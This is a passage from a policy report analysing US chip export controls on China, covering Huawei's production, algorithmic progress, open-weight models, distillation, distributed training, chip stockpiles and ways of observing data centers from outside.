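However, more memory won't be enough for Huawei to catch up this decade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios shows that Nvidia would produce about 99 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone, which puts Huawei at around 1% of Nvidia's compute. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets domestically, it would reach about 11%.

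### Chipmaking machines and software

The controls on chipmaking equipment have lasted better than the controls on chips. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the best machines, especially those for EUV. *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the Chinese chip industry, cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, with the first working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. ASML took about five years to get from a prototype to volume production. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography to contribute until after 2030.

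Software is different because China lacks a mature product of its own, which foreign governments can't withhold. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that lets developers program its chips, in 2007, and Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. Blablová and Rahman describe CANN as unstable, badly documented and prone to crashes, and report that Huawei sends teams of engineers to help customers move their code. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although its rated speed is about 76% of the H100's. CANN's problems shrink as more developers use it and report faults.

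### Models trained on Chinese chips

A report that a model "runs on Huawei" can refer to any of three stages, which differ in how hard they are to move to Huawei's chips. Pre-training builds a model's basic abilities from a huge body of text and can require tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. Post-training refines those abilities for particular tasks, usually with fewer chips. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, is the easiest stage to move because each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips.

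Chinese chips have been widely used for inference since early 2025, when Huawei's cloud service began offering models from DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou. DeepSeek optimized its April 2026 model, V4, for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it. Alibaba also runs its cloud model service on Chinese chips.

The best example of post-training on Chinese chips dates from June 2026. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team adjusted all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek did not do the work itself.

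Chinese chips have made the least progress in pre-training. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, which the speech technology company iFlytek released in January 2024. Huawei has also trained models on its own chips, but has used only several thousand at a time.

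DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next generation, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called training on domestic chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets and expected Huawei to deliver the hardware by early 2027. It also cites an estimate that a model of 2 trillion parameters would need about 60,000 910Cs. That is a seventh of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and many other companies want them.

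Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on November 19, 2026 that the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports the statement but doesn't specify whether it covers pre-training. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Beijing developer of the GLM models, has worked with Huawei on systems that use Ascend chips, but that doesn't establish that it has pre-trained a flagship model on them.

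A developer can switch to domestic chips in stages. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Cutting off such a company's supply of Nvidia chips would then have little effect on the models it already offers, and would mostly delay its next large one.

### What a complete cut-off would leave

According to a forecast from the first half of 2026, China would still depend on foreign chips for most of the AI compute it acquired that year. The total would equal about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s, and about 25% would be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei Ascends that foreign fabs had made illegally.

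| Source | Share | B300-equivalents | After a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 60% | 192,000 | 0 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 15% | 48,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 320,000 | 80,000 |

On this forecast, a cut-off that also stopped all smuggling would have reduced China's new compute by three-quarters. The forecast left out rented computing, which the cut-off would also have hurt. One cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might alone have reached 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer.

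Most of the forecast imports did not arrive. The forecast's 192,000 B300-equivalents amount to between 485,000 and 655,000 H200s, depending on whether the chips are compared at 16-bit precision or by TPP. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong fall within that range. But Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales to China as of April. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 would pay for only 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia booked most of those sales at another time.

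Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express. Even if all ten approved buyers had done so, the total would be 100,000 chips, or 30,000 to 40,000 B300-equivalents, which is at most about a fifth of the forecast. If the other sources were unchanged, domestic chips would make up about half of what China acquired.

Domestic chips may well have a larger share than the forecast suggests. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. By total processing performance (TPP), that equals about 258,000 B300s, more than three times the forecast's figure for domestic chips. Much of the difference probably comes from Huawei's 950PR chip. The forecast assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's production, but according to Epoch AI, the 950PR avoids that limit by using other memory.

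How much of Huawei's production would survive a cut-off therefore depends heavily on where the 950PR's memory is made. If it is Chinese, Huawei could have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 without any foreign memory. If it is foreign HBM, the figure falls to about 120,000, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. Even then, one developer with all of those chips, running them at 40% of their top speed, could complete the earlier hypothetical training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 12 days. China's problem is that many developers and all of their users must share the supply.

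### Does denying chips slow China or build its industry?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls keep Chinese AI short of compute, and that Beijing would seek independence whatever Washington did. CFR estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, says in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing wants both to import the best chips and to build its own industry, so selling to China won't keep it dependent.

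Opponents of export controls believe that cutting China off from American chips created a Chinese competitor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial version of this argument in November 2025, when he said that "America must win the support of every developer", including those in China. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. The standard example is Huawei, which developed its own chip technology after the United States cut it off in 2019 and released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC in 2023. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, now leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for over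 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

The two sides disagree less about controls on chipmaking equipment than about controls on chips. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, says that broad bans on chip sales are hastening China's rise, but it wants to keep the controls on EUV and other advanced equipment. Either kind of control gives a country a reason to make its own chips, but equipment controls also make that harder to do.

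#### Policy before 2022 and sales since

China was already working toward independence in AI chips before the first export controls on them in October 2022, which supports the view that Beijing would have pursued it anyway. A 2017 state plan named hardware as one of China's weak points in AI, and large subsidies followed. Alibaba founded its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and a company can't design such a chip in the few months after an export ban.

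State ambition alone had not persuaded many customers to buy Chinese chips. Before the export controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market. By Huang's account, its share fell to 50% by May 2025 and to zero by the spring of 2026. Huang had an interest in overstating the loss, and licensed sales resumed later in 2026, but Huawei's orders confirm that customers were moving away from Nvidia. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Customers who had long preferred Nvidia began buying worse domestic chips once they could no longer rely on getting Nvidia's.

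Washington and Beijing both contributed to that shift. After Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing restricted the chips. CFR had called China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The H200 restrictions are evidence against that reading, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell. They are stronger evidence against Nvidia's argument that selling chips to China preserves its dependence, since sales can do that only if Beijing allows the purchases. Still, years of changing US rules may have taught Beijing to distrust American supply, and it might have let the chips in if the controls had never existed.

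#### What the memory shortage shows

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the clearest case of an export ban working, at least for a time. Nearly two years after the ban, no Chinese company made HBM in volume, and the shortage limited Huawei's production. But the ban also gave CXMT its customers, because a chip designer that could buy from SK Hynix would have little reason to test memory from a supplier three to five years behind.

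Chinese companies can still buy ordinary memory from abroad, yet CXMT became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 by one count and 7% by another. In NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, the Chinese company YMTC had 38.5% of its home market, ahead of Samsung's 33.5%. These cases count against the claim that cutting off foreign supply is what creates Chinese suppliers, though the comparison is imperfect because HBM is harder to make and the worldwide shortage helped every memory company.

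When a factory already sells everything it makes, extra demand raises its prices and profits but doesn't immediately raise its output. Huawei can't meet the orders it has, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. Wu said in September that demand for Alibaba's AI services far exceeds what the company can supply. Denying chips probably has a faster effect on software, because developers who must use Ascends have to make CANN work.

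#### How Chinese developers reacted to the November 2026 rule

The rule on rented computing hit Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, especially hard. The company rents the computing it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months, and it expects that interval to grow to at least 12 months if it loses all overseas access, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said computing available in China could not make up the shortfall, and estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around mid-2027.

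Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. So the rule seems likely both to slow the company and to bring Chinese chipmakers a customer that had avoided them. These accounts come from anonymous sources and describe expectations. Moonshot may also have reasons to overstate the harm, for example to win scarce domestic chips.

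Z.ai's flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late, and the rule could push it into 2027. It was behind schedule before the rule took effect, partly because US companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much chip supply alone matters.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined US chip restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term but also "a huge boost" to the switch to domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese developers would have to rely more on domestic hardware.

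However, the most ambitious moves toward Chinese chips came before the rule. News of DeepSeek's plan for V5 appeared on November 3, more than two weeks before the rule took effect, and Alibaba was already training on its own chips when the rule began. Earlier controls or pressure from Beijing may have influenced both companies.

#### Evidence that could settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that export controls on finished chips slow Chinese developers now and make them more willing to use domestic hardware. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines slow production of that hardware. Over the next few years, the controls on memory and machines will probably matter more for how independent China becomes, because Chinese factories can't yet meet existing demand.

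In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models trained fully on domestic chips perform. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. A competitive V5 pre-trained entirely on Ascend chips would show that at least one leading Chinese developer can work without Nvidia, but not whether the controls caused this.

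Testing whether chip sales keep China dependent on Nvidia would require seeing what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. If Washington allowed steady sales, Beijing let the chips in, and companies returned to Nvidia for pre-training and ordered fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, that would support the claim that selling preserves dependence. The case for selling would be much weaker if Beijing kept imports out, or if companies stayed with Huawei even though better Nvidia chips were available.

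The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment can be judged by CXMT's HBM yields and volumes, which should become clearer in 2027, when the company plans to expand. If CXMT reaches large volumes mainly with Chinese equipment, the controls will have delayed China by only a few years and left it with a supplier beyond Washington's reach. If yields stay near 30% while SK Hynix and Samsung move on to newer generations, the controls will still be holding back production, however strongly Beijing and Chinese companies want to replace foreign chips.

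## Developers that need few chips or already have them

A developer can also operate outside the chip supply chain if it needs few new chips. Training methods improve every year, so reaching a given capability takes less and less computing power. Some developers avoid much of the training by downloading a finished model or training their own on another model's answers. Others already own enough chips to keep working for years.

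### How fast compute requirements fall

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. At a rate of 3× a year, a capability that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach last year takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP this year. Despite its name, the term covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

Researchers mostly estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from released models. They choose a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measure how fast that minimum fell. The best-known estimate, for 2012 to 2023, is about 3× a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best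 guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The interval is wide because there is little good data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software at any moment. A critic of one such estimate argued that if this assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

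If compute requirements fall by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes for a capability that costs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today to cost 10<sup>24</sup> is

*t* = log 100 ÷ log *r*

| Yearly rate | Years until 10<sup>26</sup> becomes 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 |
| 3× | 4.2 |
| 10× | 2.0 |
| 50× | 1.2 |

On the assumptions used earlier, 757 H100s, the most that a foreign data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license, would take more than five years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but 19 days to complete one of 10<sup>24</sup>. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a limit that keeps today's frontier capabilities out of reach will stop doing so in about two years unless BIS lowers it.

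Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. If better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a capability tenfold each year, its dollar cost would fall 200-fold in two years. A developer that can't buy new chips would get only the algorithmic part of that saving.

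Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the overall rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from leading developers using more compute for training. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10<sup>23</sup>.

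### Spreading capabilities and a moving frontier

Falling compute requirements help developers with many chips too. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer invests in compute, *f*<sub>h</sub> converts the money into compute, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts the compute into performance. Both functions improve over time. As a result, a given performance needs less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

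Suppose that one developer trains with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and another with 10<sup>24</sup>, and that algorithmic progress makes training 10× more efficient each year for both. After two years, the smaller developer can match the larger one's first model. By then, the larger developer can use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model that would originally have required 10<sup>28</sup>. The smaller developer is still two years behind, but it now has a capability it lacked before.

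The access effect makes it harder for governments to keep a dangerous capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, out of most hands. The cost of developing a given capability falls every year whatever the leading developers do, so chip controls can only delay its spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use the delay to build defenses with their better models, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. They doubt that this would work in biology, where attack may be much easier than defense.

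Some dangerous capabilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train. A compute threshold meant for frontier language models, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would be a million times too high to catch a specialized biological tool of that size.

For governments that want to hold a lead, the performance effect is a threat mainly when the leader stops improving. Improvement can stop because a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives much advantage. It can also stop because a government or company slows development to make it safer, while a rival keeps getting better results from the same chips each year. In the example above, a two-year pause would erase the larger developer's lead.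 *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore proposes asking how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down.

Both effects weaken fixed compute thresholds. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that regulators would have to keep lowering a threshold to catch models of the same capability, which would mean monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulating AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Barnett therefore argues that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some limits on research.

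### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which lets them skip training, the most expensive stage of development. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The best open models need more than a hobbyist's computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, although eight of Nvidia's newest could be enough for light use. Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, but that estimate allows the open models whatever hardware they need. On the capability index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below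 the top score of roughly 63, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it.

A university or a criminal group with one server can have an open model somewhat behind the frontier, run it without following the developer's usage rules, and train it further for its own purposes. But one server can run only a few copies at once, and a service with millions of users needs thousands of chips. Chip controls therefore restrict large-scale use of an open model much more than they restrict who can have one.

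They also can't recall a model after its release. The files fit on an ordinary hard drive, and copies spread within hours. If the United States cut Moonshot off from all chips, Kimi K3 would work as well as before, and only Moonshot's later models would be affected. To stop people from running a dangerous open model, governments would have to find and monitor every group of chips big enough to run it. Barnett adds that even a developer that never released its model could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy.

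Governments have more influence before an open model is released than after, because the supply of good open models depends on a few companies that choose to publish them. As of April 2026, Alibaba was leaning toward closed releases, and Meta had been moving away from its earlier commitment to openness. Chinese companies make most of the popular open models, so Beijing has most of this influence. Beijing's influence extends to some American companies, because prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

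### Distillation as a remaining dependence

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a 2024 project described in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, for a total of 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples.

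Training on a stronger model's outputs appeals to developers short of chips because the model's maker has already used the compute needed to find good solutions. American companies spend more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer with fewer chips can buy a good solution once and train on it many times.

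Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small models have a limited capacity to learn from larger ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 59.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. A developer that distills another's model also needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

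A developer that relies on distillation needs fewer chips, but it needs continued access to someone else's models. The extent to which Chinese companies rely on distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

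China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, and that US companies distill Chinese models extensively. It threatened countermeasures but also offered talks. It disputed how the US described the practice more than whether the practice occurs. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as standard. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

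Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Hindustan Times, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. On that estimate, Chinese developers would still be within about a year of the frontier without it.

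A rough calculation also suggests that Chinese developers have had some help. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could faster algorithmic progress or the larger compute supplies of other Chinese companies, such as Alibaba.

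### Whether access to models is a chokepoint

Access to the best models can look like a chokepoint because a few American companies sell it and can see every request. This visibility has helped Anthropic monitor how its models are used. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). By September, it had counted more than 180 million messages that five firms collected in five months.

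Denying distillers access to a model is harder than denying them chips. The US agencies describe distillers who send requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A single buyer who gets access can also copy the model's answers for everyone else, whereas a chip can serve only one owner at a time.

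Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to stop an exploit that exposed their models' working, and have improved their detection of distillation campaigns. Anthropic also charges for some suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. The company says these measures have cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99% and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, but that they may not work for long.

Even a cut of that size may leave a follower enough data for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion, while distilling R1 took around 4 billion. Matching a current frontier model across many tasks probably takes far more, but these figures suggest that blocking has to be nearly complete to stop a follower from learning narrower skills.

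Developers could go further and keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, but they would lose more sales. The US agencies suggested a cheaper method, giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. Customers whom a provider wrongly suspects would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Denying access can probably slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a November 2026 estimate that their lag could grow to nine months as the US government restricts chip rental and companies block distillation. But denying access also reduces the United States' bargaining power. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict the use of their models to train competitors, so a Chinese developer would gain nothing by promising to obey American demands unless the US government and the companies offered legal access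 in return.

Cutting developers off from distillation may also encourage independence, as cutting them off from chips has. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, which he thought could help a developer catch up but rarely overtake. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can afford this because it has other income, but a smaller developer may not be able to.

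There is a case for leaving some access to American models open. Distillers learn from what leading developers have already built, so if American companies slowed down, the Chinese developers that depend on them would too, as Hindustan Times points out. Developers that had learned to manage without American models would have less reason to slow down.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only at intervals, so developers can connect them with ordinary long-distance links.

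Google DeepMind's version is called DiLoCo. According to Clark's *Import AI 398*, a newsletter from early 2025, an improved form cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold. The sites send parts of the model in turn instead of all at once, keep training during the transfer, and round the numbers they exchange to 4 bits. In real tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, it produced about the same quality as the earlier method. Evidence for models of 100 billion parameters came only from simulations.

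The company Prime Intellect used an open version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a model of that size on an assumed trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>. INTELLECT-1 showed that the method works outside the laboratory, but at a scale far below the frontier.

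A developer with a strong reason to spread out could tolerate some inefficiency. With 750 H100s at each of 20 sites, it would complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 97 days if the distance between sites caused no loss, and in about 129 days if it wasted a quarter of the work. Each site would be below the size that triggers the November 2026 rule.

Distributed training reduces the number of chips a developer needs in each place, but not the total. It therefore does little to weaken rules based on counting chips when suppliers sell them, but much more to weaken rules that depend on detecting large clusters. The November rule applies to the combined number of chips in linked data centers, so on paper it covers the 20 sites, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing that they are linked.

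Barnett suggests several responses. Regulators could limit an unmonitored cluster's memory, because in the simplest form of distributed training each site must hold the whole model. They could also lower the number of chips a site may have without monitoring, though this would require more inspections. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent adversary might disguise them.

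### Living off a stockpile

Leading developers usually stop using a chip for frontier training about four years after its release, mainly because better chips are available. A developer relying on chips it already has, whether bought legally or smuggled in, can keep using them until they fail or the electricity costs too much.

If a share *d* of the working chips fails each year, *N*(1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> of the original *N* chips still work after *t* years. The table assumes a stock of 20,000 H100s and a failure rate of 5% a year. It compares the stock's compute with that of a leading developer that starts with the same amount and increases it 4.1-fold every year, the historical growth rate for notable models. The last column shows how much compute today's algorithms would need to match a 100-day training run on the stock, assuming algorithmic progress of only 3× a year.

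| Years after cut-off | Working chips | Leader's compute advantage | Value of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 1× | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1 | 19,000 | 4× | 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 3 | 17,100 | 80× | 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 5 | 15,500 | 1,500× | 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |

The developer soon falls too far behind the frontier to compete, but its own models keep improving. A higher chip failure rate would make little difference. If 20% failed each year, about 6,600 chips would still work after five years, and a 100-day run would still be worth about 80 times as much as at the start.

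A state that expects an international ban on advanced AI has a reason to hoard chips beforehand, as Barnett warns. It may also keep some of its chips in military data centers that it won't open to inspectors.

The last column depends on the developer learning about new methods. That has become harder because leading companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A developer with old chips has to rediscover unpublished methods, hire people who know them, or copy them from open models.

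## Finding AI development without suppliers' records

A government that wants to know how many Nvidia chips a developer owns can ask Nvidia. If the chips came from Huawei, it can ask the Chinese government, which has no duty to answer, or gather the information itself. "National technical means" are a state's own ways of observing others without their consent, mainly satellites and the interception of communications. Governments also recruit informants and read what companies and officials publish.

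### What outsiders can observe

Epoch AI's public catalog of large AI data centers shows how much people can learn without classified tools. Epoch AI first finds an address from published satellite images or from text such as a building permit. It then looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, which make AI data centers recognizable from above. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and finish construction.

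Cooling equipment is a good clue to a site's size because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly from its cooling, then works out how much compute that power can support, which requires information about the chips. Its entry for a Nebraska site, *Google Omaha*, lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts (MW), rising to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power rises by two-thirds, but compute more than quadruples because the newer chips are more efficient. An analyst who sees the cooling equipment but doesn't know which chips are inside could easily misjudge the compute by a factor of two or three.

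Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, released one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that was sharp enough to show heat from the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Heat can show that many chips are working, but not whether they are training an AI model.

Documents can reveal a planned site before construction begins. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports Bloomberg's finding that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 projects. One state-owned data center in Yiwu County was due to hold about 70% of the computing capacity. Such approvals don't show whether the applicants obtained the chips they planned to install. Strider (2025), a strategic intelligence company, said in May 2025 that it had identified 207 Chinese-owned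 AI data centers, of which 106 were operating.

Investigators can use trade records to trace chips that cross a border. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China. But chips delivered from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center leave no customs record.

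Electricity records can reveal a large load that barely changes between day and night, a possible sign of AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that bitcoin mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills also fit this pattern. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records.

Intercepting a training run's traffic has limited promise because the chips exchange most of their data over the site's internal network, and little of it needs to leave the building. Messages between people are probably more useful, since a large project has to order equipment, recruit engineers and report to someone. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring where AI researchers work, and five include protecting whistleblowers.

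Human sources can also reveal a project's purpose, which a photograph can't. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical intelligence cheap but fill it with noise and disinformation.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations, heat | Nothing |
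| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Permission to fly, unless the flight is covert |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Cooperation from the utility |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Access near the site, unless agents place them secretly |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, purchases, staffing | Nothing |
| Informants | Location and purpose | Nothing, though the state may punish them |
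| Permits, tenders, company reports, job advertisements | Planned capacity, owners, hiring | Continued publication |

Ground sensors are useful for confirming suspicions about a site, even an underground one, but not for searching a whole country. Access to published documents is easy to lose, because a government can stop releasing them once it learns how foreigners use them.

### New chips, hidden capacity and monitored sites

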